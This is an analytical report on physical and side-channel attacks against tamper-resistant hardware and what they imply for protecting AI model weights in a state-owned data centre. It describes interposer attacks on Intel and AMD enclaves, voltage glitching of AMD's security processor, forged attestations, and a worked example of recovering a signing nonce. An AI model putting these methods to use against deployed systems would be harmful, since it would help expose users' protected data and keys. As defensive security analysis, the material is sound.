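In March 2015 The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, about American attempts to break Apple's security. The effort began in 2006, before the first iPhone went on sale, according to *CIA worked to break Apple encryption* (2015). The researchers worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, and presented their findings at a secret annual conference. *Snowden docs show CIA's attempts to defeat Apple device security* reports that the CIA's Information Operations Center sponsored the conference.

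Two of the conference abstracts describe attempts to extract the group ID key from the A4, the chip in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. All A4 devices were believed to share this key. The ACLU's copy of *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* describes a side-channel attack that measured the chip's electromagnetic emissions during encryption. *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor* proposes getting the key by taking the chip apart. The side-channel talk took place on 15 March 2011, less than a year after Apple sold its first A4 device.

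The group ID would have let analysts decrypt the software that starts the phone and search it for bugs, though it would not have unlocked anyone's phone. One purchased device would have been enough for the whole product line. According to both abstracts, the agencies wanted the group ID because they were "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", many of them public, and Apple kept fixing them. American intelligence was therefore relying partly on the same bugs as the jailbreakers in 2011.

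The side-channel abstract describes progress but not a successful attack. According to a post in *Apple's Special Sauce* on the Cryptography mailing list, The Intercept's article meant that the researchers had broken both Apple's encryption and the Trusted Platform Modules that guard keys in PCs. The abstracts don't support that, at least for the A4. The approach was sound, however, since the German side-channel attack on the iPhone 4 in 2021 recovered another key from the same chip. The government's researchers had started ten years earlier, so they may well have succeeded later.

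The other well-documented case is the ANT catalogue, a list of surveillance devices available to American intelligence, which leaked in 2013. It includes implants that agents hid in other people's equipment, in some cases by intercepting it during delivery. Harrison and colleagues asked whether a sound design would have prevented the hardware implants. One implant attached to a debugging port that a server's maker had left active. Another sat in a network socket and read or altered traffic that standard encryption would have protected. Others exploited flaws in how computers handled USB devices, or plugged into an expansion slot whose devices could read and write the computer's memory.

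A group of hobbyists built open-source versions of several of the implants, and blamed "design flaws" that a 12-year-old could exploit. Harrison and colleagues conclude that better design could have stopped all but a few of the implants. One exception was a device that needed almost no power of its own. An agent aimed a radar beam at it from a distance, and the reflected waves carried the picture from an analogue video cable. Unlike a digital signal, an analogue one has no accepted method of encryption.

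The catalogue shows that a state will use a simple flaw when one is available. It is weak evidence about well-protected chips, because the computers targeted in it mostly had no defence against physical tampering. Both leaks also describe only one country's agencies, as they were well over ten years ago. States don't announce their successes, so the public record can show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens. There is no known case of a state extracting a key from a hardened chip, which could mean that it has never happened or that nobody has leaked it.

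### What AI has changed so far

Some of a state's advantage has been that it can pay many skilled people for a long time, and AI can now do part of their work. The best measurements are of the step after imaging, when analysts have a netlist and need to work out what it does. A netlist might use dozens of unnamed gates to show what an engineer would write as "counter + 1".

Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, divided netlists into pieces and gave each to a separate AI agent to rewrite as readable code. A proof tool checked that each rewrite behaved exactly like the original gates, and sent the agent a counterexample if it didn't. A plain copy of the gates would also pass this check, so the team measured simplification too:

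R = 1 − (logic operators after) / (logic operators before)

A result counted only if the rewrite had fewer than 40% as many operators as the netlist. The method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and circuit, compared with six when a model received the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, the median cost was under a dollar.

The largest circuit the method recovered, part of an old Intel processor, had 20,794 gates, and each run cost about $25. That circuit is about a fifth the size of the smartcard in the table. The netlists also lacked the errors that dirt and uneven polishing cause in real images. When Efe and colleagues hid the functions of some gates, as some chipmakers do by disguising them, the method could no longer prove that it had recovered the original design.

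AI also helps with fault injection, where an attacker has to find the right combination of settings such as timing and voltage. In *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation*, Kim and Han (2026) trained models to predict which settings would work on two ordinary microcontrollers. Their search found up to 26.7 times as many working settings as the best earlier methods, but this figure doesn't measure how much sooner it found the first one.

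In the conference talk *AI go Beep Boop!*, Laurie (2026) said that six weeks of automated glitching had failed, and that a conversation with ChatGPT then led to success in seven minutes. This is a single case, and he may have learned something useful from the failed weeks. Engineers at the test-equipment company Keysight are also exploring AI agents that adjust voltage glitches overnight on a commercial AI chip, according to the course description *Glitching Edge AI*. They aim to make the chip misidentify objects, not to extract secrets.

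AI already greatly reduces the work of reverse engineering device software. *Everything I own, owned* describes how Claude Opus 5 reverse engineered the software of a webcam, a monitor, a microphone, a video adapter and a lamp in a total of about 13 hours of machine time, with 98 prompts. Only the lamp checked signatures on its updates, and the model found a way to switch the check off. None of these devices was protected nearly as well as a console. In a similar experiment by the security company Bishop Fox, Claude had the technical knowledge of a senior researcher but failed to detect when it was stuck, so a person had to suggest another approach.

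No one appears to have published a measurement of how much AI shortens a complete physical attack on a hardened chip. The tests so far cover analysis, software and the search for settings, where cheap models help a hobbyist at least as much as a government. A state still has the advantage in the physical work, which involves stripping the chip's layers, running the microscopes and obtaining enough chips to destroy in the process.

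## How have data-centre processors fared in physical attackers' hands?

Attackers have defeated the security features of server processors without an electron microscope or an ion beam. In 2021 a university team used a $30 microcontroller, and in 2025 two other teams used a small circuit board placed between the memory and its socket. Of the hardware that outsiders have publicly attacked, these processors are the closest to the machines that run large AI models.

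### What the processors promise

Cloud customers run their software on another company's machines, whose administrators can normally read everything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this. Intel's SGX, which also guarded Ultra HD discs on PCs, isolates part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. In all three, the processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that stays inside the chip.

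Before sending any data, the customer requests an attestation from the machine. The chip signs a statement of its firmware version and the software it has loaded, using a key that depends on a secret in its fuses. The customer checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's maker. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a similar feature, which Nvidia calls confidential computing.

Intel and AMD exclude most physical attacks from these promises. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that one cloud company usually both owns the hardware and runs its system software. The customer has to trust that company not to tamper with the running chip, while distrusting its software. This may be reasonable for a large cloud provider, but it makes no sense if the data centre's owner is the attacker.

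Some services used TEEs in that situation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine anywhere, as long as it passes attestation. Their operators often argued that physical attacks required an expensive laboratory. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) had worked out a protected program's pattern of activity by watching the unencrypted memory addresses it used. Estimates put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

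### Why repeated patterns give secrets away

A server's working memory sits on modules outside the processor, so protected data must cross exposed connections, as the first Xbox's boot ROM did. The data is encrypted, but the encryption depends only on the key, the address and the data itself, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

Suppose a program is signing a message with ECDSA, the scheme Sony misused, and has picked the secret random number k = 118, or 01110110 in binary. It processes k two bits at a time and writes a matching value to one fixed address. Before it starts, it prepares all four possible values at that address, in order. An attacker watching the connection sees them in encrypted form:

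| Two bits of k | Encrypted value |
|---|---|
| 00 | 5B |
| 01 | 9F |
| 10 | 71 |
| 11 | 2C |

During the signature, the attacker sees 9F, 2C, 9F, 71. Using the table, the attacker translates these into 01, 11, 01, 10, which gives k = 118 in decimal. This is enough to calculate the private signing key without decrypting anything or learning the encryption key.

The processor could prevent this by mixing a new number into the encryption at every write, so that 9F would not come up twice for the same data. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the older SGX in PC processors did so and resisted this kind of attack. (The Xbox 360 did something similar, but with too few numbers to stop Bad Update.)

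Intel dropped this protection from its server chips so that they could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. If each 64-byte block of memory needed an 8-byte changing number, storing the numbers for a terabyte would take another 125 gigabytes, and the processor would also have to fetch and check them. Intel told Chuang's team that no update can change the encryption circuit in existing processors.

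### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three attacks of autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needed control of the server's system software, which the server's owner already has.

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and universities in Birmingham and Lübeck. Its interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. The protected program uses one address, and the attacker can use the other to copy the program's encrypted data and put the old data back later. The processor decrypts the old data normally because nothing marks it as out of date. The same researchers had created duplicate addresses without an interposer in 2024, and Intel and AMD had blocked that method in software. KU Leuven puts the cost of the new hardware at less than €50.

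WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads memory traffic. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that this was enough to extract cryptographic keys from SGX. Like Battering RAM, it worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

TEE.fail, by the same developers, then extended WireTap to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. It used an interposer built with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser. The whole set-up cost less than $1,000.

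SGX and TDX require an Intel server to have at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, but the equipment could monitor only one channel. Chuang and colleagues therefore worked out how the processor assigns addresses to modules and changed the operating system to put the target data on the monitored channel. The processor keeps recently used data in its internal memory, so they repeatedly emptied that memory to force the data back across the channel. They also controlled when the protected program ran so that they could record at the right moment.

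Researchers recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also extracted signing keys from standard encryption software in a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. AMD had added a feature to those chips that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it does not hide data crossing the connection to the memory. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

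| Attack | Published | Memory | Targets | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 30 September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Early October 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Interposer up to $1,000 | Cryptographic keys |
| TEE.fail | 28 October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, signing keys on AMD |

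The makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It planned no fix for either attack.

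AMD launched its Zen 5 server chips in October 2024, about a year before TEE.fail broke them. That interval can't be compared directly with those of the consoles, because console makers were trying to keep the owner out, whereas Intel and AMD had decided not to defend against someone with an interposer. The attacks therefore show how little protection these chips give customers who rely on them for something their makers never promised.

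### One stolen key for many machines

An attestation proves that its signer has a genuine chip's key. If the key has never left the chip, the attestation also proves that the chip is doing what it describes. An attacker who has extracted the key can run the customer's software in an ordinary virtual machine and sign a statement that the machine is protected. The statement passes the customer's check, and the customer sends the data.

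An attacker can extract the key from one processor at home and use it to vouch for computers that have no trusted execution environment (TEE). Revoking a stolen key is of limited use, because the manufacturer has to find out which chip it came from, and the attacker can buy another chip.

Nvidia's GPU feature failed in the same way, although nobody broke the GPU. In a system that uses the feature, the processor and the GPU each supply an attestation. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's and passed on a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer. Software in the protected virtual machine normally checks that the attestation comes from the GPU it is using, but the attackers controlled that software, so they could get the attestation from anywhere. They ran a programming tool and a chat interface for a language model without any protection, and both passed Nvidia's check.

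The team also broke Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, without using a forged attestation. All the computers that verified the network's transactions shared one master key, so watching the memory of a single computer exposed the whole network's secrets, a class break like those of early pay-TV cards.

Several blockchain services have responded by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only individual processors known to be in guarded buildings, much as banks did with their security modules. But a location check works only if the customer trusts whoever guards the building.

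### Glitching AMD's security processor

AMD's chips contain a small security processor that starts first, manages the memory encryption keys and signs attestations. AMD introduced it in 2013, the year the Xbox One went on sale. The Xbox One's security processor, also in an AMD-built chip, is probably related, though it is unclear how much of their design they share. The PlayStation 5's security processor certainly belongs to AMD's family, and tihmstar expected his findings on it to be useful against several other AMD chips.

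*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues, August 2021) showed that voltage glitches worked on all three generations of AMD server chips then on sale, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The Zen 3 server chips had been out for about five months. The attack needed a microcontroller that cost about $30 and a flash programmer that cost about $12.

The security processor's boot ROM reads AMD's public key from flash memory, compares its hash with a stored one, and then uses the key to check the next program. The attackers replaced AMD's key with their own and signed their own program to match. They then had to make the hash comparison pass even though the hashes differed.

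The attackers lowered the voltage using the regulator already on the circuit board. AMD's processors adjust their supply by sending commands to this regulator, so the attackers connected the microcontroller to the same wires and sent their own. One command requested a voltage too low for the chip to work, and another restored the old value before the supply had fallen all the way. The delay between the two commands determined how far the voltage fell.

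The glitch was also easy to time, since the microcontroller could count the boot ROM's accesses to the flash memory. After a failed glitch, the accesses stopped and the microcontroller restarted the machine. If they continued, the chip had accepted the false key.

On the Zen 3 chip, six of the last 4,653 tries succeeded, or about one in 775. Each try took 3.14 seconds, most of it spent resetting the board, which works out to about 41 minutes per success. The reported average was 46.5 minutes on Zen 3 and 13.5 minutes on Zen 1. Finding the right settings for a new chip took less than a day.

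By the end, the attackers were trying delays within a range of only about 50 billionths of a second. Random pauses in the boot ROM just before the check would have made such a narrow range useless. The Xbox One's boot ROM, from eight years earlier, had such pauses. AMD apparently had not designed its chip to resist the owner, as Microsoft had.

Buhren's team used the glitch to install altered firmware that decrypted a virtual machine's memory even when its owner had forbidden this, and the machine still passed attestation. They also used it to extract the secrets from which the chips calculate their attestation keys. AMD replied that the attack had little practical importance because it required physical access to a server. According to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, Buhren answered that the attacker can use any chip of the right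 type and doesn't need access to the one running the victim's software.

Securing the voltage regulator would not have been enough. An attacker could replace the regulator if the chip accepted only authenticated voltage commands, and could still cause faults with an electromagnetic pulse if the regulator were inside the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels think circuits that detect sudden voltage changes are promising, but warn that the circuits may miss some glitches.

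### Keys that should have survived a break

AMD had tried to make its attestation keys renewable. In SEV-SNP, each firmware version gets its own key, so a customer can reject keys from versions with known flaws. The chip calculates these keys by applying a one-way function to a secret.

Suppose there are only three versions. Version 3, the newest, gets the secret s itself, version 2 gets H(s), and version 1 gets H(H(s)). Someone who breaks version 2 can apply H again to get version 1's value, but can't reverse H to get version 3's. AMD's version numbers go up to 255, and version v gets the secret after 255 − v applications of H. (The real scheme repeats this for several layers of firmware.)

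The glitch defeated the scheme because the boot ROM read the version number from the program it was about to start. The attackers labelled their program version 255, so the boot ROM gave it the value from which all the others can be calculated. They could then calculate valid keys for every firmware version, including future ones from AMD, so no update could restore trust in that chip.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got the same secret from Zen 3 server chips using only software. They ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in the boot ROM's firmware decryption that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They found that AMD had stopped programs from reading the important fuses but not from changing them. They could therefore get the secret either by burning their own public key into the chip and starting a program with a high version number, or by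 recovering the secret one bit at a time.

### Later glitches and AMD's changing response

Researchers have also glitched a Zen 4 chip, the Ryzen 8600G, according to Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), which summarises AMD's bulletin of 12 August 2025. The 8600G is a desktop chip, so the result does not prove that Zen 4 server chips fail in the same way. AMD again considered the attack outside its threat model. On the same day, AMD also responded to voltage faults in protected virtual machines on a Zen 2 server chip. AMD thinks integrity checks in its newer server chips may deter such attacks, according to Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines* (2025).

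A year later AMD was more willing to act. Its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, published on 11 August 2026, acknowledges an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the security processor of server chips from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD still considers the attack out of scope but began releasing fixes in November 2025. The bulletin credits Muyan Shen and doesn't explain the method. Since firmware updates help, the flaw seems not to be entirely in the boot ROM.

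An operator may not need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, a 2026 attack, used the server's own configuration settings to read protected memory and forge attestations on Zen 5 processors. AMD has issued firmware updates for it.

### What is harder to reach

The memory in an AI accelerator is much harder to tap than a server's. Nvidia's H100 keeps its main memory in stacks inside the same package as the GPU, where there is no socket for an interposer. The chip uses five stacks, each with 1,024 data lines. Huang had decided against tapping the first Xbox's memory because it had 128 data lines, even though they ran across an open circuit board. Because Nvidia relies on the package for protection, the H100 does not encrypt this memory, so an attacker who tapped it would find readable data.

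No one appears to have publicly reported tapping this memory or physically extracting an attestation key from one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. But TEE.fail shows that an attacker might not need to do either, because they could use a forged attestation to persuade the customer to send the data to an unprotected machine.

Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin platform in January 2026 and describes it as extending confidential computing to a whole rack, including the links between chips. Someone who taps those links should find only encrypted traffic. The platform's Vera processor is Nvidia's own design, so a stolen Intel key would not let an attacker impersonate it. However, Vera's working memory is still outside the processor's package, and the success of an attack like TEE.fail there would depend largely on whether the encryption changes with every write. Nvidia also offers Rubin GPUs for machines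 with Intel or AMD processors, whose customers would still depend on attestations from Intel or AMD.

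## How long could such hardware protect model weights held by a state?

Suppose an AI developer sells the use of its best model to a foreign government that won't send its data abroad. The developer ships sealed servers to the government's data centre, and the servers decrypt the weights only inside their chips. The government may run the model but not copy it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of on-site service as one of the attractions of confidential computing, because a developer could use hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. A government could also get such servers by seizing a foreign company's data centre on its territory.

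*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 "a form of digital rights management for AI models". The comparison is fair because the government, like the owner of a film player, has everything needed for decryption in its own building. The table sets out the argument from past breaks to these servers, with the main objection beside each premise.

| Premise | Objection |
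|---|---|
| People who seriously attacked tamper-resistant devices usually broke them, typically within about two years. | Most of those devices were cheap consumer goods. Nobody has publicly extracted keys from an IBM 4758 by physical means. |
| A state can do whatever those attackers did. | There is no known case of a state extracting a key from a hardened chip. |
| A state would try, because weights are worth far more than games or television. | If the developer finds out, the state may lose access to later models and face sanctions. |
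| The state can prepare the attack on chips it bought beforehand. | The developer can use very new chips, or chips that it never sells. |
| One success is enough, and nobody can recall a copy. | There are only a few sites to watch, and a server can erase its keys when it detects an intrusion. |
| The copied weights will still be valuable. | Rivals catch up, so weights lose value while the attack is under way. |

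If all six premises hold, the hardware can delay a state but can't keep the weights from it. The most serious objection is that a server could in principle use the same sensor mesh as the 4758 to detect tampering and erase its own keys, but no AI server on general sale appears to be built that way. The fact that no state is known to have defeated such hardware is much weaker evidence, because states are secretive.

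Model weights are clearly a bigger prize than pay-TV. A new pay-TV break was worth up to $5 million to pirates. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, though that includes the cost of running models. Even a $50 million attack would be cheap by comparison. A state would probably pay less than the full price, because RAND points out that it already has staff and tools from earlier operations.

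### Why one success is enough

A state needs an attack to work only once, while a console owner wants one that works whenever the console starts. Suppose a glitch succeeds once in ten million tries and each try takes three seconds, about as long as it takes on AMD's security processor. The average wait for a success is nearly a year, so nobody would buy a modchip that used this glitch. A state with a hundred servers authorised to run the model could attack all of them at once and expect a success in about three and a half days.

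Giving each server a unique key helps less than it does with bank cards, because every server's key unlocks the same weights. The state can attack whichever server is easiest to break. The developer could split the model so that each GPU can decrypt only its own share. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the state would have to break all of them to get the full weights.

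The size of the weights also gives less protection against the owner of the building than against an outside thief. RAND assumes that theft is easier to notice or prevent when the file takes up terabytes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI companies against the most capable states, would physically limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, two terabytes would take more than seven months to leave. But the owner of the building can record the encrypted weights when they arrive, and would then need only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

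The developer can make such recordings useless by encrypting each delivery with a temporary key and erasing that key once the weights are loaded. The state then has to attack a running server. This is where tamper response helps most. Suppose an attack works one time in 20 and erases the weights when it fails. A state with dozens of servers could keep trying, but the developer will notice servers going silent. If it stops the service after three losses, the state's chance is only

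1 − 0.95³ = 14%

The state can improve its odds by practising on other machines first. If practice raises the success rate to 50%, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is 87.5%. The state can also attack many servers on the same night, or claim that servers lost in failed attacks broke down on their own. Without a right to inspect those servers, the developer can't tell whether an attack or an ordinary fault disabled them.

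Renewal is useless once the weights have been copied, but the developer can limit how long the weights are exposed. Pay-TV cards worked until they received an order to stop, so owners kept them working by blocking the order. Petrie's proposed off-switch for AI chips would avoid this with a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless new permission arrives. A server could similarly erase the weights unless the developer sent new permission every few days. The state would then have to finish its attack before the developer withdrew the model.

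### A simple model of protection time

Let B be the number of months from the hardware's first sale to a working attack, and A the number of months from first sale to the arrival of the weights. Let R be the time needed to repeat the attack on the servers that hold them. The weights are then protected for

P = max(B − A, 0) + R

months. The first term is zero if the attack is ready before the weights arrive. If a break takes 24 months and the weights arrive 18 months after first sale, they have 6 months of protection plus R. The table leaves R out.

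| Time to break (B) | Weights arrive at first sale | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 24 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 36 months | 36 | 30 | 18 | 6 |
| 72 months | 72 | 66 | 54 | 42 |

R was usually small in past breaks. Repeating the glitch on AMD's Zen 3 chips took under an hour, and Roche's attack on the YubiKey took about a day. R could be larger for model weights. If the state has to break 13 GPUs and each takes two weeks of laser work, one team needs 26 weeks, which adds six months of protection. But 13 teams working in parallel need only two weeks, so R mainly depends on how many specialists and instruments the state has.

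Times to break vary so much, however, that six months is not a typical outcome. Nineteen of the devices compared earlier have been broken. If someone had put weights into each of them 18 months after first sale, about nine would already have been broken. The others would have protected the weights for between five months and twelve and a half years, with a median of about 19 months.

A sensible developer would avoid hardware that someone had publicly broken, so the 19-month figure looks like the right one to use if devices with no public break have no secret one either. However, a state that already has a secret attack will let the developer install the servers and then use the attack on them.

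The longest survival times also overstate how long a determined attacker needs. The Xbox One and Infineon's secure elements went unbroken longest, but the researchers who broke them each needed only about two years. For ordinary commercial hardware, 24 months therefore seems a reasonable value for B, though a large state team might need less time.

The developer has more control over A than over the other two quantities. It can raise protection from 6 months to 24 by delivering the weights on the day the chip goes on sale. If it uses chips that it never sells, the state can't practise attacking them before the delivery, but outsiders can't test them either. Raspberry Pi learned of the RP2350's flaws only because it had invited people to look for them.

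### How fast do weights lose value?

Protection only has to last as long as the weights are worth stealing. Roodman and Bye's paper for the research group Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

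If the value of stolen weights falls at the same rate as this cost, the share left after t months is

13^(−t/12)

Other estimates suggest a slower fall in cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems from one mathematics competition fell only 3.23-fold a year.

| Annual fall in cost | Value left after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
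|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 56% | 31% | 10% |
| 5-fold | 45% | 20% | 4% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 13-fold | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

On these figures, even six months of protection is valuable, and two years would make the theft almost pointless. The early months may matter more than the table suggests, because Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition removes it.

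The same explanation is a reason to doubt that the rate applies to the strongest models. Epoch AI measures how quickly cheaper models match a score that an earlier model reached. While one model is ahead, nobody else sells its capability at any price, so its weights keep their value until another model catches up, and the estimate doesn't measure how long that takes.

A low market price also doesn't help a state that isn't allowed to buy, which would have to wait for a model with freely downloadable weights or train its own. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. About a year is therefore a fair estimate of how long the weights of an ordinary commercial model stay worth stealing, but this estimate doesn't apply to models that developers don't release.

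The value of those models may not depend on what customers pay for answers. Thiergart and colleagues consider a company close to automating its own AI research, where a model is worth more for improving its successor than for serving customers. A state that stole such a model could use it the same way, and the state's lead might then grow even as the stolen model became outdated.

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. One reader of their article objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may come from subsidy rather than better technology.

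A thief also needs computing power, though a modest amount is enough for many purposes. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Automating research would take far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. A state limited to a site like that could use a stolen model for espionage or hacking, but could run far fewer copies than the developer could.

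If the weights stay valuable for a year and arrive 18 months after the hardware first goes on sale, the hardware has to last 30 months from that date. Only about a third of the 19 broken devices lasted that long. If the weights arrive on the day of first sale, the hardware has to last 12 months, which nearly two thirds of the devices did. Delivering the weights early therefore almost doubles the chance that the same chip protects them for as long as they are valuable.

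### Who controls the building?

Most published plans for protecting weights from states rely on keeping the attacker out of the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five categories by capability, and defined a security level to match each. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including defeating physical hardware security, an armed break-in and a military takeover.

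But RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. Protecting weights from a government that has the servers in its own data centre is harder still, so a system that meets SL5 in California might not meet it there.

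Thiergart and colleagues liken the attacker to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft standard would require the company to cut the machines off from outside networks, build guarded rooms that meet the rules for classified information, and let nobody work in them alone. It also calls for tamper protection around an AI chip's computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted. Commercial chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory, and chipmakers leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

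RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models, with equipment that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND says developers could build them today with proven technology if they accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. These protections don't help if the attacker is the state that owns the building, because it would also employ the guards.

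### Delay and cost instead of certainty

The more careful defenders of confidential computing claim only that it makes theft harder. Gekker and colleagues rank it fourth in importance among measures for AI security and note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all backed it, but they write that current versions were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an earlier RAND report, according to which the H100's security features make circumvention more expensive but do not protect the GPU from physical attack.

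The 2025 attacks on server memory contradict a claim by the vendor Vaultody that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". RAND's guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats the claim.

The modest claim is easier to defend, but delay and cost are not equally useful against a state. Let V be the value of the weights to the state, p the chance that the attack succeeds and C its cost. Let q be the chance that the developer finds out, and L what the state loses in that case. The attack is worthwhile if

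p × V > C + q × L

Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion, the attack costs $50 million, and p and q are both 50%. The left side is then $500 million, far more than the cost of the attack even if that doubled to $100 million. At Epoch AI's rate, a six-month delay cuts V to about $277 million and the left side to $139 million. If the attack still costs $50 million, the delay lowers the loss from discovery needed to deter the state from $900 million to about $180 million.

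A developer should therefore care more about how many months a defence adds than about the price of breaking it. Detection could also deter a theft that the hardware can't prevent, because a state that had come to depend on the developer's service could lose access to it and to every later model. But a state at war, or one that had already seized the servers, would have little left to lose from being caught.

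### Can detection replace prevention?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for enforcing AI treaties only has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find, because a state laboratory can probe or edit a few chips but not thousands. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on the same principle for nuclear material. The paper describes state tampering with the chips' design or manufacture as a greater concern, since one hidden flaw could affect a whole production run.

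This standard suits limits on how much computing a state may do. To break such a limit, a state has to defeat many chips and use them for months, and inspectors may catch it before it gains much. But a state can steal weights by defeating a single chip in one night. According to the paper itself, nobody can control copied weights the way inspectors control fissile material.

Petrie's off-switch depends on the same difference. He proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each AI chip, with each block stopping part of the chip when its permission runs out. The main threat he considers is a secret $1 billion non-state project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Defending against a state that openly attacks its chips is the more ambitious case.

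Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of disabling 10,000 blocks in a row is

0.999^10,000 = 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

and the attacker then has to start again on the next chip. The main design stores no secret that an attacker could extract, because the blocks only check signatures. Weights are a secret, and the chip has to have them in usable form. An off-switch could stop a state from using captured chips, but not from running stolen weights on other ones.

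In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about mechanisms inside the chip. They see "severe security challenges", including suppliers that the other side doesn't trust, and think states may have to replace insecure chips. They expect states to be able to get around both these mechanisms and external monitoring devices until research progresses substantially.

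One proposal combines six separate sources of evidence: the chips' own security features, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. If one fails, another may still reveal a violation. If weights were stolen, a whistleblower's report would probably come too late to protect the model. But the prospect of such a report raises the chance that the theft is detected, and the developer could then withhold the next model.

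### A module built for weights

Gekker and colleagues also describe a device designed for this problem, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and run the entire model inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Users could send it questions and receive answers, but it would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data.

In the proposed chip, the weights go into memory that can be written only once. A separate area holds questions, intermediate results and answers, and only fixed pathways connect the two. An independent circuit raises an alarm if the chip performs an invalid operation. Engineers might be able to prove important properties of such a simple device mathematically, but doing so for an ordinary GPU is probably impractical.

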